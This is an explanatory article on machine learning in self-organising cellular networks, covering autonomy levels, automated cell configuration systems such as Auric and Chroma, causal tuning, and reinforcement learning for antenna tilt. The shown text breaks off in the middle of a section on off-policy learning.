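# Machine learning in self-organising cellular networks: what has been automated and what people still control

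## How a cellular network is tuned, and what it means to hand the work to machines

A self-organising network (SON) is a cellular radio network in which software configures, optimises and repairs cells with little or no manual work. Mobile operators began deploying this software around 2009, with fourth-generation (4G, or LTE) networks, and for years most of it followed rules that engineers had written. Machine learning replaces some of those rules with behaviour the software learns from data.

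A base station is the equipment, usually on a mast or roof, that exchanges radio signals with phones. A cell is the area served by one antenna sector of a base station on one frequency. A typical site has three sectors facing different directions, and each sector may use several frequencies, so one site can serve a dozen cells. The base stations and their controllers form the radio access network (RAN), which connects phones to the operator's core network.

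### Settings and measurements

A base station has hundreds of adjustable settings. One of the most important is the vertical tilt of the antenna. Tilting it further down concentrates the signal near the mast and reduces interference further away, but it also weakens the signal at the edge of the cell and can leave a gap in coverage. Transmission power has a similar trade-off, because a stronger signal reaches further but interferes with more phones in neighbouring cells. Other settings control handover, the transfer of a connected phone from one cell to another. An offset sets how much stronger the neighbouring cell's signal must be before the transfer starts, and a timer sets how long it must stay stronger. Phones bounce between two cells if the offset is too small and the timer too short, while a call may drop before the transfer if they are too large and too long. No setting has a fixed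 correct value, because each cell affects conditions in the cells around it, and traffic and buildings change.

Engineers judge a setting by several kinds of measurement. Reference signal received power (RSRP) is the strength at which a phone receives a cell's reference signal. It is measured in dBm, a logarithmic unit, so a phone at −110 dBm receives a thousandth of the power of one at −80 dBm. RSRP shows whether there is coverage, but a phone with a strong signal can still get poor service if the cell is full or a neighbouring cell interferes. Operators therefore also track key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measures of service quality such as the share of calls dropped in a cell. Base stations count these events continuously, but a total for the whole cell does not show which street has the problem, so operators send out vehicles with measuring equipment. These drive tests are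 expensive and cover only the route and hour of the drive. Phones can supply much of the same information through a feature called "minimisation of drive tests", in which they report radio measurements to the operator, with their location where it is available.

Operators have long collected more of this data than they used. Moysen and Giupponi (2017), in *From 4G to 5G*, surveyed the sources and found that operators mostly used performance figures to trigger an alarm when an indicator passed a threshold, and an engineer then investigated. Charging records went to customer service, and the network departments typically had no access to them. Operators normally discarded the control messages that phones and base stations exchange after using them, although these messages hold detailed information on coverage, mobility and interference.

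### Three families of tasks

The Next Generation Mobile Networks alliance (NGMN), a group of operators, drew up requirements for removing manual work from this process. Operators wanted to lower costs, and the settings and the dependencies between them were becoming too numerous for experts to tune by trial in the field. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, took up the requirements in Release 8, its first specification of LTE, starting with the installation of new base stations and their lists of neighbours. Release 9 added load balancing, handover optimisation and interference coordination, and Release 10 added coverage optimisation, energy saving and outage handling.

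Engineers sort these tasks into three groups. Self-configuration brings new equipment into service. When a base station powers up, it connects to the core network and to its neighbours, tests itself and reports its status, while other functions give its cells an identity and fill in their neighbour lists. Self-optimisation adjusts settings in response to measurements while the network is running. Self-healing detects faults and limits their effects, for example by raising the power of the cells around one that has failed. Self-healing matters because a base station serves its area with little or no redundancy, as Moysen and Giupponi point out.

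A self-organising network (SON) function is a single automatic task within the network, such as load balancing, with its own inputs, settings and goal. The table matches the main functions to the settings they change, following Moysen and Giupponi.

| SON function | Inputs | Settings changed | KPIs to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Load reports from neighbouring cells | Handover offsets between cells | Service quality, capacity |
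| Handover optimisation | Handover requests and reports, reports of lost radio links | Handover offsets and timers, smoothing of measurements | Dropped calls, lost links, back-and-forth handovers |
| Coverage and capacity | Phone measurements | Power, antenna settings, coordinated near-silent intervals | Coverage, data rates in the cell and at its edge |
| Interference coordination | Interference and power indicators from neighbours, phone measurements | Power, antenna settings, coordinated near-silent intervals | Interference between cells |
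| Outage compensation | Phone measurements | Power and antenna settings of neighbouring cells | Size of the outage |
| Energy saving | Load reports, phone measurements | Cells on or off | Energy consumption |

Several rows share the same settings, so two functions with different goals can push one setting in opposite directions.

### From fixed rules to learning

*Autonomous Wireless Systems with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes decision-making in classic self-optimisation as "deterministic with rule-based logical functions not supporting learning", but notes that self-healing already made some use of learning from feedback. Moysen and Giupponi judged that products on the market also relied mainly on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that their automatic processing rarely did more than react to a threshold. Engineers still fixed most network faults directly.

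A rule might lower a handover offset by one decibel whenever more than 2% of handovers fail. It makes the same correction in a city square and beside a motorway, regardless of the result last time. A learned model can use the record of earlier changes to estimate what a one-decibel change will do in a particular cell. *IEEE's Self-organizing networks*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, describes more recent self-optimisation functions that use models to predict how a change of settings will affect dropped calls, data rates and interference. But an engineer can read a rule and work out what it will do, whereas a learned model is only as good as its data and may behave oddly in conditions that the data did not include.

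Supervised learning uses examples that each pair a set of inputs x with a known output y. The algorithm searches for a function f(x) whose predictions come close to the known outputs, and engineers then test the function on examples held back from training. In a network, x might be the radio measurements that a phone reports and y the quality of service its user received. The operator can then estimate quality where it has only the measurements.

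Unsupervised learning algorithms look for groups or outliers in unlabelled data. This suits the search for silent outages, in which a cell stops serving users properly but raises no alarm. There may be few labelled examples of such failures, but the measurements around the affected cell differ from those around healthy ones. An outlier is not always a fault, since a cell beside a stadium can also produce unusual measurements on match days.

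Reinforcement learning means learning which action to take in each situation from the rewards that follow past actions. For antenna tilt, the situation (or "state") could be the current angle and the load of the cell, the action a change of one degree, and the reward the resulting improvement in data rates. Q-learning, the method that researchers have tried most often in these networks, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

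Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the estimate for tilting down is 2.0, the reward is 1.0 and the best next action has a value of 3.0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 2.0 + 0.1 × (1.0 + 2.7 − 2.0) = 2.17. The algorithm must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and on a live network a bad choice means worse service for subscribers. Engineers therefore compare a learned controller with a baseline policy, the existing rule set known to be acceptable, and keep that policy as a fallback.

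By 2017 researchers had tried all three types of machine learning, mostly choosing between them according to the task. In the literature that Moysen and Giupponi reviewed, reinforcement learning was the main method for settings that need repeated adjustment. Researchers used Q-learning for load balancing, handover and interference. For tilt and power they usually combined it with fuzzy logic, which uses degrees such as "fairly loaded" instead of sharp thresholds. Some handover studies instead applied unsupervised learning to signal strength and angle of arrival, to learn where a handover should go ahead. For outage detection, researchers used anomaly detection, comparison with the most similar past cases, and Bayesian classifiers, which work out the most probable cause from the symptoms. Self-configuration had attracted little interest, and the survey's table lists only one study of it, on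 assigning identities to cells.

The survey shows what researchers thought worth trying, but it is weaker evidence of how well the methods worked or whether they were ready for live use. In one comparison on outage compensation, a reinforcement learning method beat fuzzy logic alone, but the comparison came from the paper that proposed the winning method. Researchers also had little to test on, because privacy and commercial concerns meant that operators seldom released detailed data. With access to such data, one study of fault diagnosis was able to use measurements from a real 3G network alongside a simulator.

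### Where the software runs, and how fast

Where a SON function runs limits the data it can use and how quickly it can react. A centralised function runs in the operator's management system, where it has data from many cells and enough computing power to optimise them jointly, but it works slowly. A distributed function runs in the base station and can respond within milliseconds, but it uses a narrower range of data. Moysen and Giupponi note that distributed functions were usually specific to one vendor and did not interact easily with another's.

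Open RAN, a set of specifications for building radio networks from different suppliers' parts, adds a common platform for control software, the RAN intelligent controller, which comes in two versions. The non-real-time controller is part of the management system and runs programs called rApps, whose control loops take a second or longer, and often minutes or hours. An rApp might train a model on last week's data or work out new antenna tilt settings for a district. The near-real-time controller sits closer to the base stations and runs xApps, with loops of roughly ten milliseconds to one second, fast enough to steer individual phones between cells. The base station itself makes faster decisions, such as which phone transmits in the next millisecond. The non-real-time controller can send policies to the near-real-time one, so an rApp may set goals and limits for an xApp.

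These time scales also determine how people can control the system. An engineer can review a proposal to re-tilt twenty antennas before it takes effect, but nobody can approve the ten decisions an xApp might make each second. People instead set the xApp's goal, its limits and the conditions for switching it off in advance.

An open-loop system recommends a change that a person applies, while a closed-loop system applies the change and reacts to the result. Labels don't reliably show which kind a system is. *Zero Touch Management* (2022), a survey of network automation, describes its subject as "fully autonomous" management, but the same passage has a human operator validate and accept every suggested change, which makes the loop open. Control engineers also use "open-loop" differently. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and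 colleagues use it for automation that carries out predefined steps without any correction from feedback, whether or not a person is involved.

### The autonomy levels

"Automatic" can describe very different divisions of labour between people and machines, so it helps to split a task into steps and ask who does each. 3GPP's specification of autonomy levels, published as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), divides a task into awareness (collecting and cleaning data), analysis (finding problems and their causes, predicting new ones and recommending remedies), decision (evaluating the remedies and choosing one) and execution. A fifth category, intent handling, covers translating an operator's or customer's goal into instructions for the other four and checking whether the network has met the goal.

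| Level | Observing | Analysing | Deciding | Acting | Handling intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Shared | People | People | Shared | People |
| 2 Preliminary autonomy | Shared | Shared | People | System | People |
| 3 Intermediate autonomy | System | Shared | Shared | System | People |
| 4 Advanced autonomy | System | System | System | System | Shared |
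| 5 Full autonomy | System | System | System | System | System |

When a district has weak coverage, an engineer at level 1 finds the weak spot, partly from data the system gathered, works out the cause and chooses a new antenna tilt, which the system then applies. At level 2 the system finds the weak spot and its cause, but the engineer still devises the remedy and decides whether to use it. Level 3 is the first at which the loop is closed. The system generates remedies and chooses among them under rules people have specified, so a change can reach the network without anyone having chosen it. The system can also predict where coverage will deteriorate. At level 4 a person sets a target for the district, and the system works out the rules and evaluates whether it has met the target.

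A note in the ETSI document gives human-reviewed decisions priority over the system's own at every level. This protects the operator's formal authority, but it helps only if someone reviews the decision in time. The specification also leaves out network planning, so even level 5 does not cover decisions about where to build.

The telecommunications industry association TM Forum has a parallel scale from 0 to 5. *Telecoms Tech News' Level 4 autonomous networks explained* reports that this scale scores the same five things, and warns against reading level 4 as a network without an operations team. The two accounts differ on level 5, and the difference is large for anyone responsible for a network. The trade publication describes a level 5 system as setting its own intents. In 3GPP's definition, the intent comes from an operator or customer, and the machine translates it and checks the outcome.

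Both organisations apply the scale to parts of a network as well as to the whole. *TM Forum's Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* divides operations into processes, sub-processes and tasks, and gives criteria for evaluating each task. An operator may therefore be at level 4 for energy saving and level 2 for handling faults, so an announcement that it has "reached level 4" means little unless the reader knows which task and which part of the network it covers.

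### One ladder or five axes

Zhang and colleagues, a group from Nokia Bell Labs and several universities, object that no single scale of automation can describe this history. Networks have become better at observing, supporting decisions, carrying out routine tasks and communicating with operators, but at different speeds. The degree of automation is therefore a poor guide to whether a system should be allowed to change the network. The group proposes profiling each system on five axes instead.

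| Axis | What it describes | Lowest rung | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logic (D0–D3) | How the system forms decisions | Fixed rules and thresholds | Planning that compares alternatives several steps ahead |
| Adaptability (A0–A3) | How its behaviour changes over time | Only by manual reconfiguration | Continuous updating within authorised limits |
| Knowledge (K0–K3) | What it has to work with | Raw measurements | Outside sources, and information on the limits of its own models |
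| Control delegation (C0–C4) | Who holds authority to act | People select and approve every substantive action | Self-government within a declared domain |
| Interface (I0–I3) | How people and other systems interact with it | Commands to single devices | Conversation and explanation |

In this scheme, the familiar autonomy levels measure only control delegation, and only coarsely. Google's B4, a system that directs traffic across the company's long-distance network, optimises against explicit goals and acts without approval inside a limited scope, which places it at D1 and C2. An assistant built on a large language model that drafts network changes may reach D2, K3 and I3, well above B4 on all three axes, but remain at C0 or C1 because a person has to commit the change. A higher level is not always better, since an optimiser with explicit constraints can be easier to audit than a learned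 policy, and a formal statement of intent that a machine can check may be safer than a conversation.

The objection is only partly fair to 3GPP, because its scale already separates the stages of a task and allows different levels for different jobs. But the scale assumes that machines take over execution early and decisions late. The drafting assistant fits no row of the table because it does much of the analysis and none of the execution. The levels also record who decides but not how. A load balancer with fixed thresholds and one with a learned policy can both be at level 3, although they will fail in different ways and need different supervision. The five axes distinguish between them, but the placements are qualitative judgements, which the authors describe as approximate, so two assessors could place the same system differently.

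Zhang and colleagues also say that before moving up the delegation axis, an operator needs evidence that the system's decision logic, adaptability and knowledge are adequate for the scope it is to control. Verification, escalation to a person and rollback (restoring the previous settings after a harmful change) can limit the damage from a mistake, but in their view they cannot make up for a controller's inadequate knowledge of the network.

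## Configuring new cells

A new base station holds little more than factory software, a serial number and a digital certificate. When a technician switches it on, it obtains a network address, opens an encrypted connection to the operator's management system and proves its identity with the certificate. The management system looks up the serial number in the site plan, then sends the current software and a file of initial settings. The base station restarts and runs its self-test, but its cells stay locked, or off air, while the operator completes their configuration.

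Fixed rules suit these steps because software can check each result, such as whether a certificate is valid or a file has arrived intact. Rules also assign a cell's identity and build its list of neighbours. Learning is more useful for settings such as handover margins and load thresholds, whose best values depend on the cell's surroundings.

### Identity and neighbours

Every cell has a unique global identity and a short number called the physical cell identity (PCI). A phone can recognise the PCI from a cell's synchronisation signals almost at once, but needs longer to read the global identity from the cell's broadcast information. Phones therefore use the PCI in their measurement reports. LTE has only 504 PCIs and 5G has 1,008, so a national network must reuse each one many times.

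Reusing a physical cell identity (PCI) causes a "collision" if two adjacent cells share it, because a phone between them cannot separate their signals. It causes a "confusion" if two neighbours of the same cell share it, because a phone's report could then refer to either.

3GPP's LTE specification allows central or distributed assignment. In the central version, the management system works out a PCI from the planned positions of the cells and sends it to the base station. The distributed version works as follows:

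1. The management system sends the base station a list of permitted PCIs.
2. The base station deletes any that phones have reported nearby.
3. It deletes those that neighbouring base stations report over their direct links, and any that its own receiver picks up.
4. It chooses at random from the rest.

A new cell has no phones reporting to it yet, so its first physical cell identity (PCI) depends mostly on planning data and may be wrong.

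Automatic neighbour relations, the function that fills in the neighbour list, needs phones on the air:

1. The cell instructs its connected phones to measure other cells. A phone reports the PCI and strength of any strong signal, including those of cells missing from the list.
2. If the PCI is unknown, the base station asks the phone to read the other cell's global identity and gives it short breaks in its own traffic to do so.
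3. The phone reports the global identity.
4. The base station adds the cell to its neighbour table, obtains the other base station's address through the core network and sets up a direct link.

The two cells can then hand phones over to each other. Engineers can override the function by marking an entry as permanent or by forbidding handovers to that neighbour. This is useful when, for example, a signal reflected across a lake causes the function to add a cell many kilometres away.

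Suppose cell A has PCI 12 and its northern neighbour, B, has PCI 47. A new cell, C, opens to the south and also takes 47, because B is too far away for C's receiver to pick up. A phone travelling south through A reports a strong signal from 47. A's table lists 47 as B, so A sends B a request to prepare for the phone and then orders the phone to move to 47. The phone tries to connect to C, which has not been prepared for it, and the handover fails. After several such failures, A can instruct a phone to read the global identity behind 47, which reveals C and the confusion.

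C now needs a PCI that none of its neighbours, or their other neighbours, uses. If the permitted list contains 12, 47, 61 and 95, and 61 belongs to another neighbour of A, only 95 remains. Software can solve this by elimination, which may be why Moysen and Giupponi found so little research on learning for self-configuration. Changing the PCI usually takes C off the air briefly, so operators prefer to do it at a quiet hour.

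### The settings that rules leave open

For most other parameters, operators use rule-books, in which engineers list default values for each type of cell. Mahimkar, Sivakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Auric*, examined more than 3,000 parameters on each of about 400,000 LTE cells in the network of AT&T, the American operator where they work. All but 65 had a short list of options that a rule-book could cover. The other 65 took values from a range, and engineers often tuned them by hand. They include a load-balancing threshold between 0 and 100 and a priority between 1 and 10,000 for choosing one frequency over another. Several of the 65 had more than ten different values across the network, and one had 200.

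Existing SON software could write the default value and check that a setting stayed within its range, but it couldn't choose a better value for a particular place. Engineers chose values from experience or by trial and error, which took hours or days per cell.

Ge, Ge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Chroma* that reinforcement learning cannot easily handle so many parameters in this search. Engineers also need several days to judge the effect of one change, because traffic varies with the day of the week. AT&T's researchers instead used the settings and changes that the company's engineers had already made.

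### Copying from similar cells

Auric recommends the values that similar cells already use. A new cell has no performance record, so Auric starts from 14 attributes the operator knows in advance. These include frequency, bandwidth, hardware, expected size and whether the area is urban, suburban or rural.

For each parameter, Auric first finds out which attributes matter. It counts how often each attribute value occurs with each parameter value and applies a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce:

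χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the observed count for one combination. E is the count expected if the attribute and the parameter were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the total number of cells. Suppose 80 of 100 urban cells have a handover margin of 4 and the other 20 have 6, while 30 of 100 rural cells have 4 and the other 70 have 6. If the type of area made no difference, each group would have 55 cells with 4 and 45 with 6. The sum is about 50.5, far above 6.6, the threshold for significance at the 1% level that Auric uses, so the software keeps this attribute.

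Auric then selects the existing cells that match the new one exactly on every attribute that matters for the parameter. It recommends a value if at least 75% of them use it. A local version compares the new cell only with those on neighbouring base stations, because engineers tune for local conditions. A street in Manhattan may need different values from a similar one in Texas.

The researchers tested the method by treating each existing cell as if it were new and predicting its settings from the other cells. In four regional markets, the version that was not restricted to nearby cells matched 95.5% of the current values. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, matched 92.1%, and a deep neural network matched 91.7%. Mahimkar and colleagues attribute the difference to rare local settings, which standard classifiers tend to treat as outliers. The version restricted to nearby cells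 matched 96.1%, and 96.9% across all 28 markets.

The reported accuracy of 96% measures agreement with the settings already in the network, so a cell could match them perfectly and still serve its users badly. Accuracy was also lower for parameters with many different values, which most need expert tuning.

The researchers asked engineers to review a sample of 54,915 mismatches. The engineers accepted 15,241 (28%) as improvements and asked for the changes, many of them in cells that earlier trials had left with poor settings. They rejected 3,075 (5%), sometimes because Auric had no information on terrain and sometimes because the existing value belonged to a trial that was still running. They could not decide on the remaining 67% without testing the changes in the network, so expert review of configuration files has limits as a test of quality.

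AT&T then used Auric in part of its network for two months, during which the operator launched 1,251 cells. Contractors had already loaded initial settings, and Auric recommended changes to 143 of the cells (11.4%). AT&T made the changes on 114 cells, altering 1,102 parameter values. The changes to the other 29 failed because engineers had put the cell on air too early or because the equipment's management system timed out. Mahimkar and colleagues report that configuration became much faster, but they give no figures for service quality on the 114 cells.

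*Aurora* (2022) extended the approach to cells already carrying traffic. It compares a cell's settings with those common elsewhere in the network and filters its recommendations by performance. According to Ge and colleagues, it adds load, user mobility and radio conditions to the attributes, so it can distinguish a crowded cell from a quiet one with the same hardware. It still treats the setting most cells use as the better one.

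### Learning from past changes

Chroma looks for changes that improved service in the past and for the kinds of cell where they did so. A change's effect depends heavily on location. In one case, engineers raised reference signal power by the same amount at three base stations. Download speeds rose at the rural station, where coverage had been weak, and stayed level at the urban one. They fell at the suburban one, probably because the stronger signal interfered with neighbouring cells. More than 60% of the types of change in the data had similarly mixed results.

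Chroma first groups changes that engineers habitually make together. It then compares each changed cell's performance before and after the change with that of unchanged cells, using a composite score for speed, coverage, dropped connections and failed access. Almost 90% of changes occurred within a week of another change on the same cell, so their effects are hard to separate. Chroma discards any case in which unrelated changes overlap, which leaves about 40% of the data.

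The software uses decision trees and a similar rule-learning algorithm to learn readable rules from the remaining cases. A rule might be that a change helps in suburban cells with high towers and a low signal-to-noise ratio. Chroma then looks for cells that fit the description but still have the old setting. It also adds changes to any dependent parameters, because the equipment may reject an inconsistent combination.

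Engineers also rated 419 types of change and were unsure about 138. For the other 281, the model trained on the cleaned data matched their ratings 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a model trained on all the data. This supports cleaning the data, but the engineers had favoured 260 of the 281, so approving every change would have matched their ratings 92.5% of the time. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that Chroma can distinguish good changes from bad ones.

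The live trial is better evidence. Chroma produced 972,436 recommendations for 17 markets, and engineers approved and applied 210,611 of them (21.7%) on 4,236 base stations. The composite score improved at 82.8% of these base stations. But the engineers chose which changes to try, and they favoured places with poor service and obvious room for improvement. The result shows that the software and the engineers worked well together, and the 78% of recommendations they did not apply might have done worse.

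Some failures had an identifiable cause. For example, one recommended change to a signal threshold had previously improved 4G service but had no effect at several sites because they had no 5G cells to take some of the traffic. The engineers kept the new value to prepare for future 5G equipment.

Discarding 60% of the data is a large loss, and Iridescence (2025), another AT&T system, is designed to recover some of it. *BLINC* (Prasad, Polese and Melodia, 2026) describes it as an extension of Chroma that relabels the confused cases in two stages instead of removing them. Ge and colleagues had suggested a way to relabel such cases. If changes A and B occurred together in one cell, the software can look for cells where only A or only B occurred and use those results to decide which was responsible.

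### When busy cells have different settings

In a 2026 presentation, *Towards Automated RAN Configuration Tuning in Cellular Networks with Causal Learning*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues from the University of Edinburgh and AT&T object that Auric and Aurora treat expert tuning as the gold standard. Engineers on a live network prefer safe values and leave much of the range untried, so software that copies them will do the same and repeat their mistakes. Auric found the 15,241 poor settings only because most similar cells had better ones. If the majority had been wrong, Auric would have recommended the wrong value.

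Using performance data instead creates another difficulty, known as confounding. A confounder is a factor that influences both the setting and the result. Engineers may raise a setting mainly in busy cells, and busy cells are slow whatever their settings. In this invented example, the high setting adds 2 Mbit/s to the average download speed in every cell:

| | Cells with low setting | Average speed (Mbit/s) | Cells with high setting | Average speed (Mbit/s) |
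|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90 | 40 | 10 | 42 |
| Busy | 10 | 10 | 90 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 100 | 15 |

A comparison of the totals suggests that the high setting costs 22 Mbit/s. Software that trusted this correlation would lower the setting everywhere and make every cell slower. The remedy is to compare cells with the same load and then average the results according to how common each load is:

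E[Y | do(T = t)] = Σ P(L) × E[Y | T = t, L]

Y is the speed, T is the setting, L is the load, and "do" means that someone imposes the setting regardless of load. Half the cells are quiet and half are busy, so the average speed is 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 12 = 27 with the high setting and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 with the low one, a true gain of 2.

*From Confounding to Counterfactuals* (Elhamirad, Thomas and Tajer, 2026) measured the same bias in a simulation of how a cell divides its radio capacity among phones. When load was low, a phone received more capacity and had less interference. A simple comparison overestimated the data rate a phone would get from the cell's full capacity by 73.3%, and adjusting for load cut the error to 9.8%.

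The adjustment works only if the data include both settings at each level of load. Without the ten busy cells on the low setting, the table would not show how busy cells perform on that setting. The operator must also have measured the confounder, and the setting must not affect it. A load-balancing threshold changes the load, so holding load constant would hide part of the threshold's effect. Some confounders are missing from the records, and Patel, Ge and colleagues argue in *Predicting the Performance of Cellular Networks* that unmeasured influences such as weather make settings alone a poor basis for predicting performance.

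Chroma avoids the error in the table by comparing each cell with its own past. But Xue and colleagues point out that methods of this type have few changes to learn from, and that traffic or weather may shift at the same time as the setting. Their system learns from all the cells, including those whose settings stayed the same. Since many confounders are hidden, it uses "front-door" adjustment, which relies on a mediator, a variable through which the setting affects the result. The method estimates how the setting affects the mediator and how the mediator affects the result, then combines the two. For this to work, the whole effect of the setting must pass through the mediator, and the hidden confounders must not influence the mediator directly. The mediator in their system is the distribution of a KPI over a period of stable settings. Weather and traffic can alter that distribution too, so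 it may not meet the second condition.

They tested the system on six months of data from more than a million cells, with 275 parameters and download speed as the only KPI. They report that it predicted the effects of changes six times as reliably as Iridescence did. An extended version, CausalTune, followed at a computer networking conference in August 2026. According to ACM SIGCOMM's *Program Details*, it used ten months of data and achieved up to three times the KPI improvement of earlier methods on data held back from training. These are estimates from past records, whereas Chroma's improvements came from changes on a working network. CausalTune's recommendations also agreed with expert engineers four times as often as its rivals' did, which its developers present as evidence of safety. Xue and colleagues object to this kind of measure, since a system that found a better value than the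 experts would score lower.

BLINC gets its causal knowledge partly from a large language model, which proposes which parameters can influence which KPIs and rules out physically impossible links. A statistical algorithm then fits the remaining structure to the data. Prasad and colleagues let the system apply its own recommendations on a private 5G network and measured data rates up to 63.5% higher. They give the baseline as the default settings in one place and as methods that use data alone in another, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The test covered only settings for phones' transmit power.

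### Which values wait for an engineer

SON software writes a cell's PCI, neighbour entries and rule-book values without human approval. People control these indirectly, through the list of permitted PCIs, the overrides in the neighbour table and the contents of the rule-book. A mistake in the rule-book affects every cell of the type concerned, so changes to it deserve more scrutiny than changes to a single cell.

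AT&T gradually automated the setting of tuned values on new cells. Auric's controller compares its recommendations with the contractors' initial settings and changes only the values that differ. At first, engineers checked each change before the controller made it, but the check became optional as they gained confidence. Mahimkar and colleagues stress that engineers needed simple explanations of the recommendations before trusting them. The controller acts only while the cell is locked, because changing some parameters requires a restart that would cut off users. Once the cell is on air, engineers monitor its traffic and service quality and restore the defaults if something goes wrong.

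If a cell uses a new frequency or type of hardware, Auric has nothing to compare it with, so the cell starts with default values and engineers tune it by hand. Chroma's changes to working cells also need approval, even for parameters that Auric can set on a new cell without review.

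## Setting coverage and capacity

A new cell starts with the antenna tilt set in its site plan, and operators keep adjusting the tilt as conditions change. Many antennas have remote electrical tilt, which lets software redirect the beam without anyone visiting the mast.

### What a few degrees change

An antenna radiates most strongly along the centre of its beam. Benzaghta, Geraci and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations*, calculate the loss away from the centre with a standard 3GPP formula:

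L = 12 × ((φ − θ) / B)²

L is the loss in decibels, φ is the phone's angle below the horizontal, θ is the downtilt and B is the beam's vertical width. The table applies the formula to a 10° beam from a 32-metre mast on flat ground.

| Position of phone | Loss at 3° downtilt (dB) | Loss at 8° (dB) | Loss at 13° (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m away, near the mast | 9.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 600 m away, at the edge of the cell | 0.0 | 2.9 | 11.9 |
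| 1,200 m away, in a neighbouring cell | 0.3 | 5.0 | 15.8 |

Tilting the antenna down from 3° to 8° gives the nearby phone about six times as much power. The phone at the edge loses half its signal, but the phone in the neighbouring cell receives only a third of the interference it did before. If the neighbouring cell's antenna is also tilted down, phones well inside both cells get a clearer signal. Each phone then needs less transmission time for the same download, so each cell can serve more phones.

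Over the next five degrees, the nearby phone gains less than 2 dB, while the phone at the edge drops to about a fifteenth of the power it had at 3°. If no other cell covers that spot, it becomes a coverage hole. Buildings and hills block and reflect signals, so the angle at which this happens differs from cell to cell, and engineers cannot calculate it from a formula.

### The rules that learning has to beat

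Vannella, Jeong and Proutiere (2020), in *Off-policy Learning for Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization*, describe a rule-based tilt controller on real 4G networks. At regular intervals, such as every weekday, it uses coverage and capacity risk scores for each sector to decide whether to tilt the antenna up, tilt it down or leave it alone. It applies the same rules to every sector and usually makes no change.

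The scores combine several measurements, including signal strength, congestion and data from neighbouring cells. *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (2022) uses an indicator of bad coverage and an "overshooting" factor, which rises when a cell's signal reaches too far into neighbouring cells. A simple rule might tilt the antenna up by one degree when the bad-coverage indicator passes a threshold, and down by one degree when coverage is good but overshooting is high.

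Engineers know roughly how badly an existing controller can behave because it has run for years. A learned controller has to produce better results while still letting engineers know roughly how badly it can behave.

### Tilt control as reinforcement learning

Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, a team from the equipment maker Ericsson and KTH in Stockholm, set up the task as follows:

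- The state of a cell consists of its downtilt and three risk scores: coverage (COV), capacity (CAP) and quality (QUAL). The quality score measures interference with neighbouring cells. All four numbers run from 0 to 1, and a high risk score is bad.
- The action is a change in downtilt of −1, 0 or +1 degree.
- The reward is r = −log(1 + COV² + CAP² + QUAL²), with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when all the risks are 0, and falls to about −1.39 when all are 1.

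Because the risk scores are squared, one large risk can outweigh several moderate ones. A single score of 0.6 contributes 0.36, while two scores of 0.4 contribute 0.32 in total. Aumayr and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the value the learner assigns to each change depends only on the reward that immediately follows.

Suppose a cell's risks are 0.6 for coverage, 0.2 for capacity and 0.2 for quality. Its signal is weak at the edge, so the controller reduces the downtilt by one degree. At the next measurement, the coverage risk has fallen to 0.4, the capacity risk is still 0.2 and the quality risk has risen to 0.35. The reward rises from −log(1.44), about −0.36, to −log(1.3225), about −0.28, so the change counts as a success.

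The quality risk has meanwhile risen by three quarters. People at the edge of the cell have a better signal and people in neighbouring cells have more interference, but the reward does not show who gained and who lost. Under this formula, the quality risk could have risen to 0.49 before the change counted as a failure. The formula gives all three risks equal weight, which is a judgement about whose service matters. If the operator had multiplied the quality term by more than about 2.4, the same measurements would have lowered the reward, and the controller would have learned to avoid the step.

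Adjusting each cell separately can also cause interference, because two neighbouring antennas may both tilt up to fill the same gap. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by including information from neighbouring cells in both the state and the reward. A separate agent controls each cell, but all the agents share one policy. They change the tilt in small steps so that each can respond to its neighbours' changes. Mendo and colleagues report significantly larger gains than a rule-based expert system achieved.

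### Learning without experimenting on customers

When Aumayr and colleagues tested an untrained learner on a simulated network, it at first performed far worse than the existing rules, especially on coverage. Performance that poor would have caused lost calls on a live network.

Most researchers therefore train in a simulator, and the quality of the policy depends on how closely the simulator resembles the network. In *Cellular Network Capacity and Coverage Enhancement with MDT Data* (2022), Skocaj, Amorosa and colleagues tried to make the simulator more realistic. They simulated a cluster of cells belonging to the Italian operator TIM, using phones' measurement reports, electromagnetic simulations and the network's own KPIs. They also added soft limits on which tilts the learner could explore during training. The learner acted only on the simulated cells, not on TIM's real network.

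#### Off-policy learning

Off-policy learning can use the operator's records, instead of a simulator, to estimate how a different policy would have performed. The records show the state of the cell each time the old rules ran, the action taken and what happened next.

The difficulty is that the old rules chose the actions, and they nearly always chose to do nothing. The inverse-propensity estimator corrects for this by giving more weight to actions that the old policy rarely took:

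R̂(π) = (1/N) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / λ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × δᵢ

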